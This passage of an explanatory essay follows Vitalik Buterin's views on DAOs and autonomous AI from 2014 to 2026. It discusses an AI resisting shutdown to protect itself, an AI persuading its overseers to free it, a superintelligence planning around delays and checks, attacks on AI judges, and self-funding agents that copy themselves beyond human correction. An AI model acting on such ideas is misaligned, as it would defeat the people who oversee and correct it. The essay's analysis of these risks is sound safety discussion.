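This kind of trust could help when one side has information that the other lacks, as when a seller knows that a batch of lemons is bad. Buterin acknowledged that it probably wouldn't help fund public goods, because people who refuse to contribute still benefit. The DAO later showed that publishing code makes an organization predictable only if someone can work out what the code will do. Its code was public, yet thousands of people invested in it despite the flaw.

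Buterin also divided DAOs into two types. Type I DAOs, such as gambling or file-storage services, can adjust a few of their own settings but often need outsiders to upgrade them. Type II DAOs can, in theory, make any decision. They might use futarchy or some form of democracy, or, if members disagreed, split into copies and let everyone choose which one to use, much as Ethereum did in 2016. It is odd that he included democracy, because his collusion test from eight months earlier would class an organization run by its members' votes as a DO rather than a DAO.

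### Could a DAO become a "seed AI"?

The day after Buterin published the post, someone shared it on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The user DanielVarga commented that an advanced DAO was "a pretty believable candidate for an uncontrolled seed AI", meaning an AI that starts small and repeatedly improves itself. Another user disagreed, because blockchains are slow and DAOs would make decisions by methods that existing organizations could also use, such as voting.

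DanielVarga replied that a DAO could get advice from faster computers elsewhere and check it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. Computer scientists have proved that a slow computer can also check answers to much harder problems by questioning a powerful computer that it does not trust. DanielVarga also pointed out that a DAO could use any decision method, not just voting, and that many DAOs with different methods might compete for resources.

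This answers the objection about speed well, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check. It is less convincing for a decision such as whether to enter a new industry, because a DAO might be able to confirm that an outside program had run correctly, but not that its advice was wise. DanielVarga argued only that people interested in how very smart autonomous software might arise should consider this route, not that DAOs were dangerous.

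On Buterin's chart, a DAO that used outside computers for advice would still be a DAO as long as it needed people to do much of its work. If machines took over that work too, it would become an AI, even if its central code had not changed.

### How the meaning of "DAO" changed

Later writers mostly used "DAO" for organizations that people run. Hassan and De Filippi (2021), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, define it as a blockchain-based system that "enables people to coordinate and govern themselves" through self-executing rules and without central control. This is close to what Buterin had called a DO. They report that the term now refers to organizations built from smart contracts on top of a blockchain, and no longer to blockchains such as Bitcoin. They also note disagreement over whether "autonomous" means that a DAO operates without any human intervention or only that no small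 group controls it.

Buterin had also used the broader meaning. His Ethereum white paper, as quoted by Hassan and De Filippi, who date it to 2013, describes a DAO as an entity whose members or shareholders can spend its funds and modify its code. In giving a narrower definition in his May 2014 guide, he was therefore trying to make more precise a word that he too had used loosely.

In *DAOs 2.0*, the investor Jesse Walden prefers Buterin's 2014 definition. He complains that the DAOs of 2020 to 2022 were more like co-ops, with "humans at the center" and little automation, and that most failed to coordinate at scale. He hopes AI agents will "put the 'A' back in DAO". One of his examples is Botto, which uses one AI model to create 20,000 to 30,000 images a week and another to filter out the bad ones. Members then vote on which of the remaining images to sell, and sales have reached $5 million.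 Walden places these voters at the edges of the organization, but they make the final choice, so on Buterin's chart Botto looks more like an organization that uses robots than a DAO.

On 19 January 2026, Buterin called for "different and better DAOs". The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reported that he considered the usual design, a pool of money controlled by token holders' votes, inefficient and vulnerable to capture. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin* adds that voter apathy had left many DAOs open to hostile takeovers.

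Buterin wanted better DAOs to settle disputes, maintain lists of safe applications and keep projects going after their founders leave. He also wanted them to improve oracles, the services that supply blockchains with outside facts such as prices. If token holders vote on the facts, an attacker can buy enough tokens to decide the answer. For example, if all of an oracle's tokens are worth $10 million and a false answer would let the attacker steal $50 million, even buying every token at that price would be profitable. Buterin had raised the same difficulty in 2014, when he imagined data suppliers tricking an automated corporation.

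He also thought DAOs required people to make too many decisions, which caused participation to fall after the first month or so. He suggested using AI to reduce this burden by supporting human judgement rather than replacing it, which would keep people at the centre in the terms of his 2014 chart.

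## Buterin's later views on AI that acts without people

In his 2014 post, Buterin ranked systems by how little they needed people, but did not ask how people could control a system smarter than themselves. He took up that problem in his 4 July 2016 essay, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and rewards that make self-interested people behave as a blockchain needs them to. X-risk, or existential risk, means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

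### Simple rules for clever agents

Buterin thought blockchain designers and AI safety researchers were both trying to work out how "a very simple and dumb system" could regulate a very smart one. Flashbots' *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, a later post on research combining the two fields, opens with this question. A blockchain's rules are short and hard to change, while the people using it are ingenious and look for loopholes. AI safety researchers likewise have to write down a goal that a superintelligent machine cannot satisfy in some disastrous way. Buterin's example was an AI told to cure cancer that decides the surest method is to kill everyone. If its makers forbid that, it might freeze everyone instead.

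He was writing a few weeks after the theft from The DAO, where the code had also allowed something its developers never intended.

Buterin described cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. The numbers are not serious measurements, but they illustrate how people's role changes. On a blockchain, simple code restrains people who are cleverer than it is, whereas in AI safety people would be the less intelligent party trying to control a superintelligent AI.

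He suggested that AI researchers could learn from several remedies that blockchain developers were trying. One was to slow everything down. Rescuing The DAO's money was possible only because the fund's rules imposed a long delay on every action. Another was to appoint curators with enough power to rescue an organization from an attack, but not enough to do serious damage themselves. Buterin compared this to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

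He also recommended formal verification, which uses one program to prove facts about another. Developers might prove that an action can never happen in less than 7 days, or that it cannot happen for 48 hours once the curators vote to block it. They could not prove that a system was honest in general, because nobody can write down everything people value.

These remedies are less reassuring against a superintelligent AI. The delay helped in 2016 because the defenders were about as clever as the attacker and could use the time to organize. A superintelligent AI might predict how people would use the seven days and plan around it. A formal proof holds however smart the AI is, but it covers only actions that go through the verified program. If the AI can persuade someone to send it money from another account, a proof about its own account won't prevent that.

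Blockchains may also make the problem harder. When the essay reappeared on LessWrong five years later, one commenter pointed out that banks try to keep out programs with no registered human owner by requiring identity documents and setting puzzles that are hard for machines. Cryptocurrency has no such checks, so a capable enough script could earn money, trade and hire people without a bank. Another reader replied that programs could already trade through any automated payment service. The commenter answered that somebody still has to open the account, but doubted that this mattered much for existential risk, since an AI that could rapidly improve itself might hijack the ordinary financial system just as easily. The comment therefore matters most for agents such as Buterin's cloud service, which can run a business but is too weak to break into a bank.

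### "Pets" and partners

By late 2023, Buterin thought that machines acting on their own might end human control, or even human life. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) described AI as "a new type of mind" that could overtake the human one. He argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI reason to gather resources, which the Earth has in abundance, and to protect itself, including from people who might try to stop it. He called this hypothesis speculative but said it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny and deserved at least some worry.

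He was also uneasy about futures in which AI treats people well. In Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, superintelligent "Minds" look after a rich and comfortable civilization. Buterin objected that the Minds are in charge, which makes the humans little more than pets. In *Star Trek*, human crews give orders to their computers, but he doubted that this could last, because the person giving orders would know less than the machine, so societies that insisted on human command would lose out to those that did not. The machine might also persuade people to free it. Buterin compared its position to being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thought most people could persuade the child to sign a paper releasing them.

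People also restrain one another by refusing to carry out orders. Buterin credited individuals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall. In 2014 he had treated independence from people as a technical property of software. He now also saw it as a political danger, because a dictator with an army of robots would not need anyone's cooperation, and people would lose the power to refuse.

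One of three ways forward that Buterin considered was for a single world body to build superintelligence, but he doubted that people would trust it. In each of nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly held by a single company, government or international group. The margin was at least two to one in seven of the polls. Respondents chose to take part, so the results show little about the wider public.

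A second possibility was for many groups to build rival AIs that would keep one another in check. Buterin knew from Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. The network is safer if no single version of its software runs on most of its computers, and only deliberate effort had brought the share of the leading version, Prysm, down from above 70% to under 45%. With AIs that improve themselves, the strongest might quickly pull so far ahead that nothing could restore the balance, and even a stable balance between superintelligent machines could leave humans as pets.

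Buterin preferred a closer partnership between people and machines. It could begin with tools such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns revising a picture. Later, brain-computer interfaces would let people exchange information with machines in milliseconds, and eventually people might run copies of their minds on computers. He argued that human feedback at every step would reduce the temptation to leave high-level planning to the AI. The essay also introduced "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, a proposal to speed up technologies that protect people from attack.

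Buterin's own point about competition is a problem for this plan. If AI thinks a thousand times faster than people, as he expected, a partnership that waits for a human decision will lose to an AI working alone. A faster connection reduces the time spent communicating, but not the person's thinking time. The partnership can therefore keep up only if the plan's later, more radical stages, which Buterin admitted "get weird", work.

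### Players, judges and a steering wheel

Buterin returned to more immediate questions in a January 2024 essay on cryptocurrency and AI. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) lists four possible roles for AI. It could act within a system, help people use one, serve as the system's rules, or be the product that a blockchain project sets out to create.

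Buterin thought the first role was the most viable, according to Cryptonewz (2024). AIs would be players in a game whose rewards ultimately came from "a protocol with human inputs". They might, for example, bet in prediction markets, where people buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. If a market offers a total profit of $10, few people will spend an hour researching the question, but a program may be able to research it for a few cents. Software could therefore make useful forecasts on thousands of questions too small to attract people. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains* quotes him as writing that such uses were "the easiest to get right" because the basic mechanism stayed roughly the same.

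He was more cautious about letting AI make the rules. The Digital Speaker's *AI in Crypto's Arena* reports his warning that AI judges in blockchain applications would be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs designed to fool them. Suppose an AI replaces J, the human judge in his 2014 website contract, and must decide whether B has finished the work. If the model is public, B can run a private copy and test thousands of versions of a bad website until one passes. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but A and B would then have to trust whoever runs it.

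Buterin's 2014 chart put software at the centre of a DAO and people at the edges. Under his 2024 approach, the rules at the centre could stay simple while AIs worked alongside people at the edges.

In February 2025 he said he preferred AI to be the engine and humans the steering wheel. People would supply a small amount of careful judgement, and competing AIs would extend it to a much larger number of decisions. For example, a fund might want to divide $1 million among 1,000 software projects, too many for any committee to compare properly. Anyone could enter an AI that proposes how to divide all the money. A human jury would study perhaps 50 randomly chosen pairs of projects, and the fund would favour the proposals that best matched the jury's verdicts. Since the AIs would not know in advance which pairs would be chosen, each would do best by predicting human judgement across the whole list.

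Unlike the 2023 partnership, this arrangement does not require people to watch every step. But the jury can guide the AIs only on what it can judge. If every AI has learned to make worthless projects look impressive, the jury may reward the AIs for doing so.

### The dispute over the Automaton

In February 2026, Buterin objected to the Automaton, Sigil Wen's self-funding AI agent, although it closely resembled the cloud service he had imagined in 2014.

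He objected mainly that it lengthened the "feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning how far an AI's activity is removed from human correction. Someone using a chatbot reads each answer and can object to it. An automaton may take many actions in a row with nobody watching, and the feedback it gets from the outside world is mostly whether its balance went up or down.

Buterin thought that AI acting without people would, for now, produce low-value output rather than solve problems people actually had. An automaton's income suggests that customers wanted something from it, but income is a poor guide to value because spam and fraud can also make money. Wen had offered little evidence that automatons were useful even by this measure.

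Buterin was more concerned that once AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, agents that humans could not easily correct would increase the risk of irreversible harm. A bad product can be withdrawn, but there may be nobody who can stop a capable agent that has already copied itself and paid for its own servers. Buterin had not considered this danger in his 2014 post.

He also criticized the project's reliance on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that uses these models depends on two large companies instead of its owner. But those companies can also cut it off, which gives people some control in an emergency. If Wen moved his agents to open-weight models in response, they would be more independent but also harder to stop.

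Wen argued in defence that developers should build autonomous AI in the open. This argument has some force if others will build such agents anyway, because outsiders can find faults in a public design while the agents are still weak. It is weaker if the public release is what makes the agents common. Buterin had written in 2023 that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, so he was unlikely to accept that someone would build the same thing anyway.

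Publishing the Automaton's code also doesn't shorten the feedback distance. Anyone can read the code, but it doesn't show what thousands of running copies are doing or give readers a way to correct them. The dispute was therefore about who can intervene while an agent is working, and publishing the design only lets people inspect it beforehand.

### Agents that vote for people

Buterin did support some uses of AI agents. In the same month, he proposed that personal AI agents help DAO members handle the large number of votes he had complained about in January. Each agent would learn its owner's views and vote accordingly. If it was unsure about an important question, it would explain the background and ask the owner.

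If a DAO holds 500 votes a year and each takes five minutes to understand, a conscientious member would spend almost 42 hours on them. A member whose agent handled the routine votes and referred the other 20 would need less than two hours.

Buterin contrasted this with a future he warned against, in which "AI becomes the government". With personal agents, members keep authority because each can instruct or overrule their own agent. An AI government would make one set of decisions for everybody.

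The proposal still lengthens the feedback distance somewhat, since nobody in the example looks closely at the other 480 votes. It could also concentrate power by accident. If most members used agents built on the same model, a bias in that model would push thousands of votes in the same direction, much like a collusion attack, even though no members had colluded. The safeguard therefore depends on agents differing from one another and on owners sometimes checking what theirs have done.

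### Plan C and who should control advanced AI

In late 2026, Buterin considered which people should control the most powerful AI. He was prompted by a post from the blogger Scott Alexander, one of Buterin's heroes since his teens.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, published on 31 October, distinguished two broad plans. Plan A is a worldwide pause in AI development, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C applies if nobody achieves that pause. The companies that take alignment (making AI share human values) seriously would stay as far ahead of the others as they could. Just before reaching superintelligence, they would pause together and use their lead for safety research. A six-month lead would give them up to six months for this work before they released their AI just ahead of the competition. Alexander called Plan C dangerous, but found it hard to think of a better one if the race continued.

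He argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA, the view that such companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit. He thought this could lose the chance of Plan C while doing little or nothing to bring about a global pause.

Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, saying he had "medium confidence" in all his conclusions. He acknowledged that Alexander was trying to do right in bad circumstances, but thought Plan C was in practice the same as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, a group believes that powerful AI is dangerous and that the group itself can be trusted, and concludes that it should build the AI first.

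Buterin based his objection on a principle from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, while violence helps both equally. Buterin thought a race to superintelligence was not an asymmetric weapon, because each competitor may sincerely believe in its cause and winning does not show that the belief was correct.

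EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's view that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The need to stay ahead would encourage secrecy, and a small circle of executives, policy advisers and government officials would make the decisions about AI. People elsewhere would depend on that circle's goodwill. Buterin argued that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focused on their own countries and gave the rest of the world nothing it could enforce.

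Alexander answered that he too preferred bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply, in which he wrote that his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he did not think the better side should surrender if bargaining failed, just as people can consider war evil without asking Ukraine to lay down its arms.

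Ben Pace offered a different comparison, in which some drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. The analogies differ over whether the better side's victory would itself be a catastrophe. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity, but a superintelligence built by well-meaning people might, if they failed to align it. Alexander's case is stronger if careful developers have a much better chance of success than careless ones, and weaker if the race leaves both with little chance.

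EconoTimes reports that Buterin presented SURA, in which worried employees resign and go public, as one option, along with leaving quietly or doing work meant entirely to benefit society. His larger proposal was to spread control more widely. He wanted many groups to have defensive AI tools, and expressed sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he called for cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

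He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" in which different jurisdictions would physically hold separate parts of a model's weights, making it harder for any one organization to control the whole. In 2013, he had similarly proposed dividing an automated corporation's secret key among many computers, to keep people from taking control of the software. The 2026 proposal was meant to keep a single group of people from controlling an AI that might give them power over everyone else.

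The sandbox and open weights cannot both apply to the same model, since dividing the weights achieves nothing once anyone can download them. Buterin may have intended the sandbox for people less comfortable with open weights than he was. When he outlined the essay, he said he would end with what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to publishing weights. Publishing a model prevents a monopoly but also gives the model to people who would misuse it. A divided model is safe only as long as the governments holding the parts do not combine them for their own ends.
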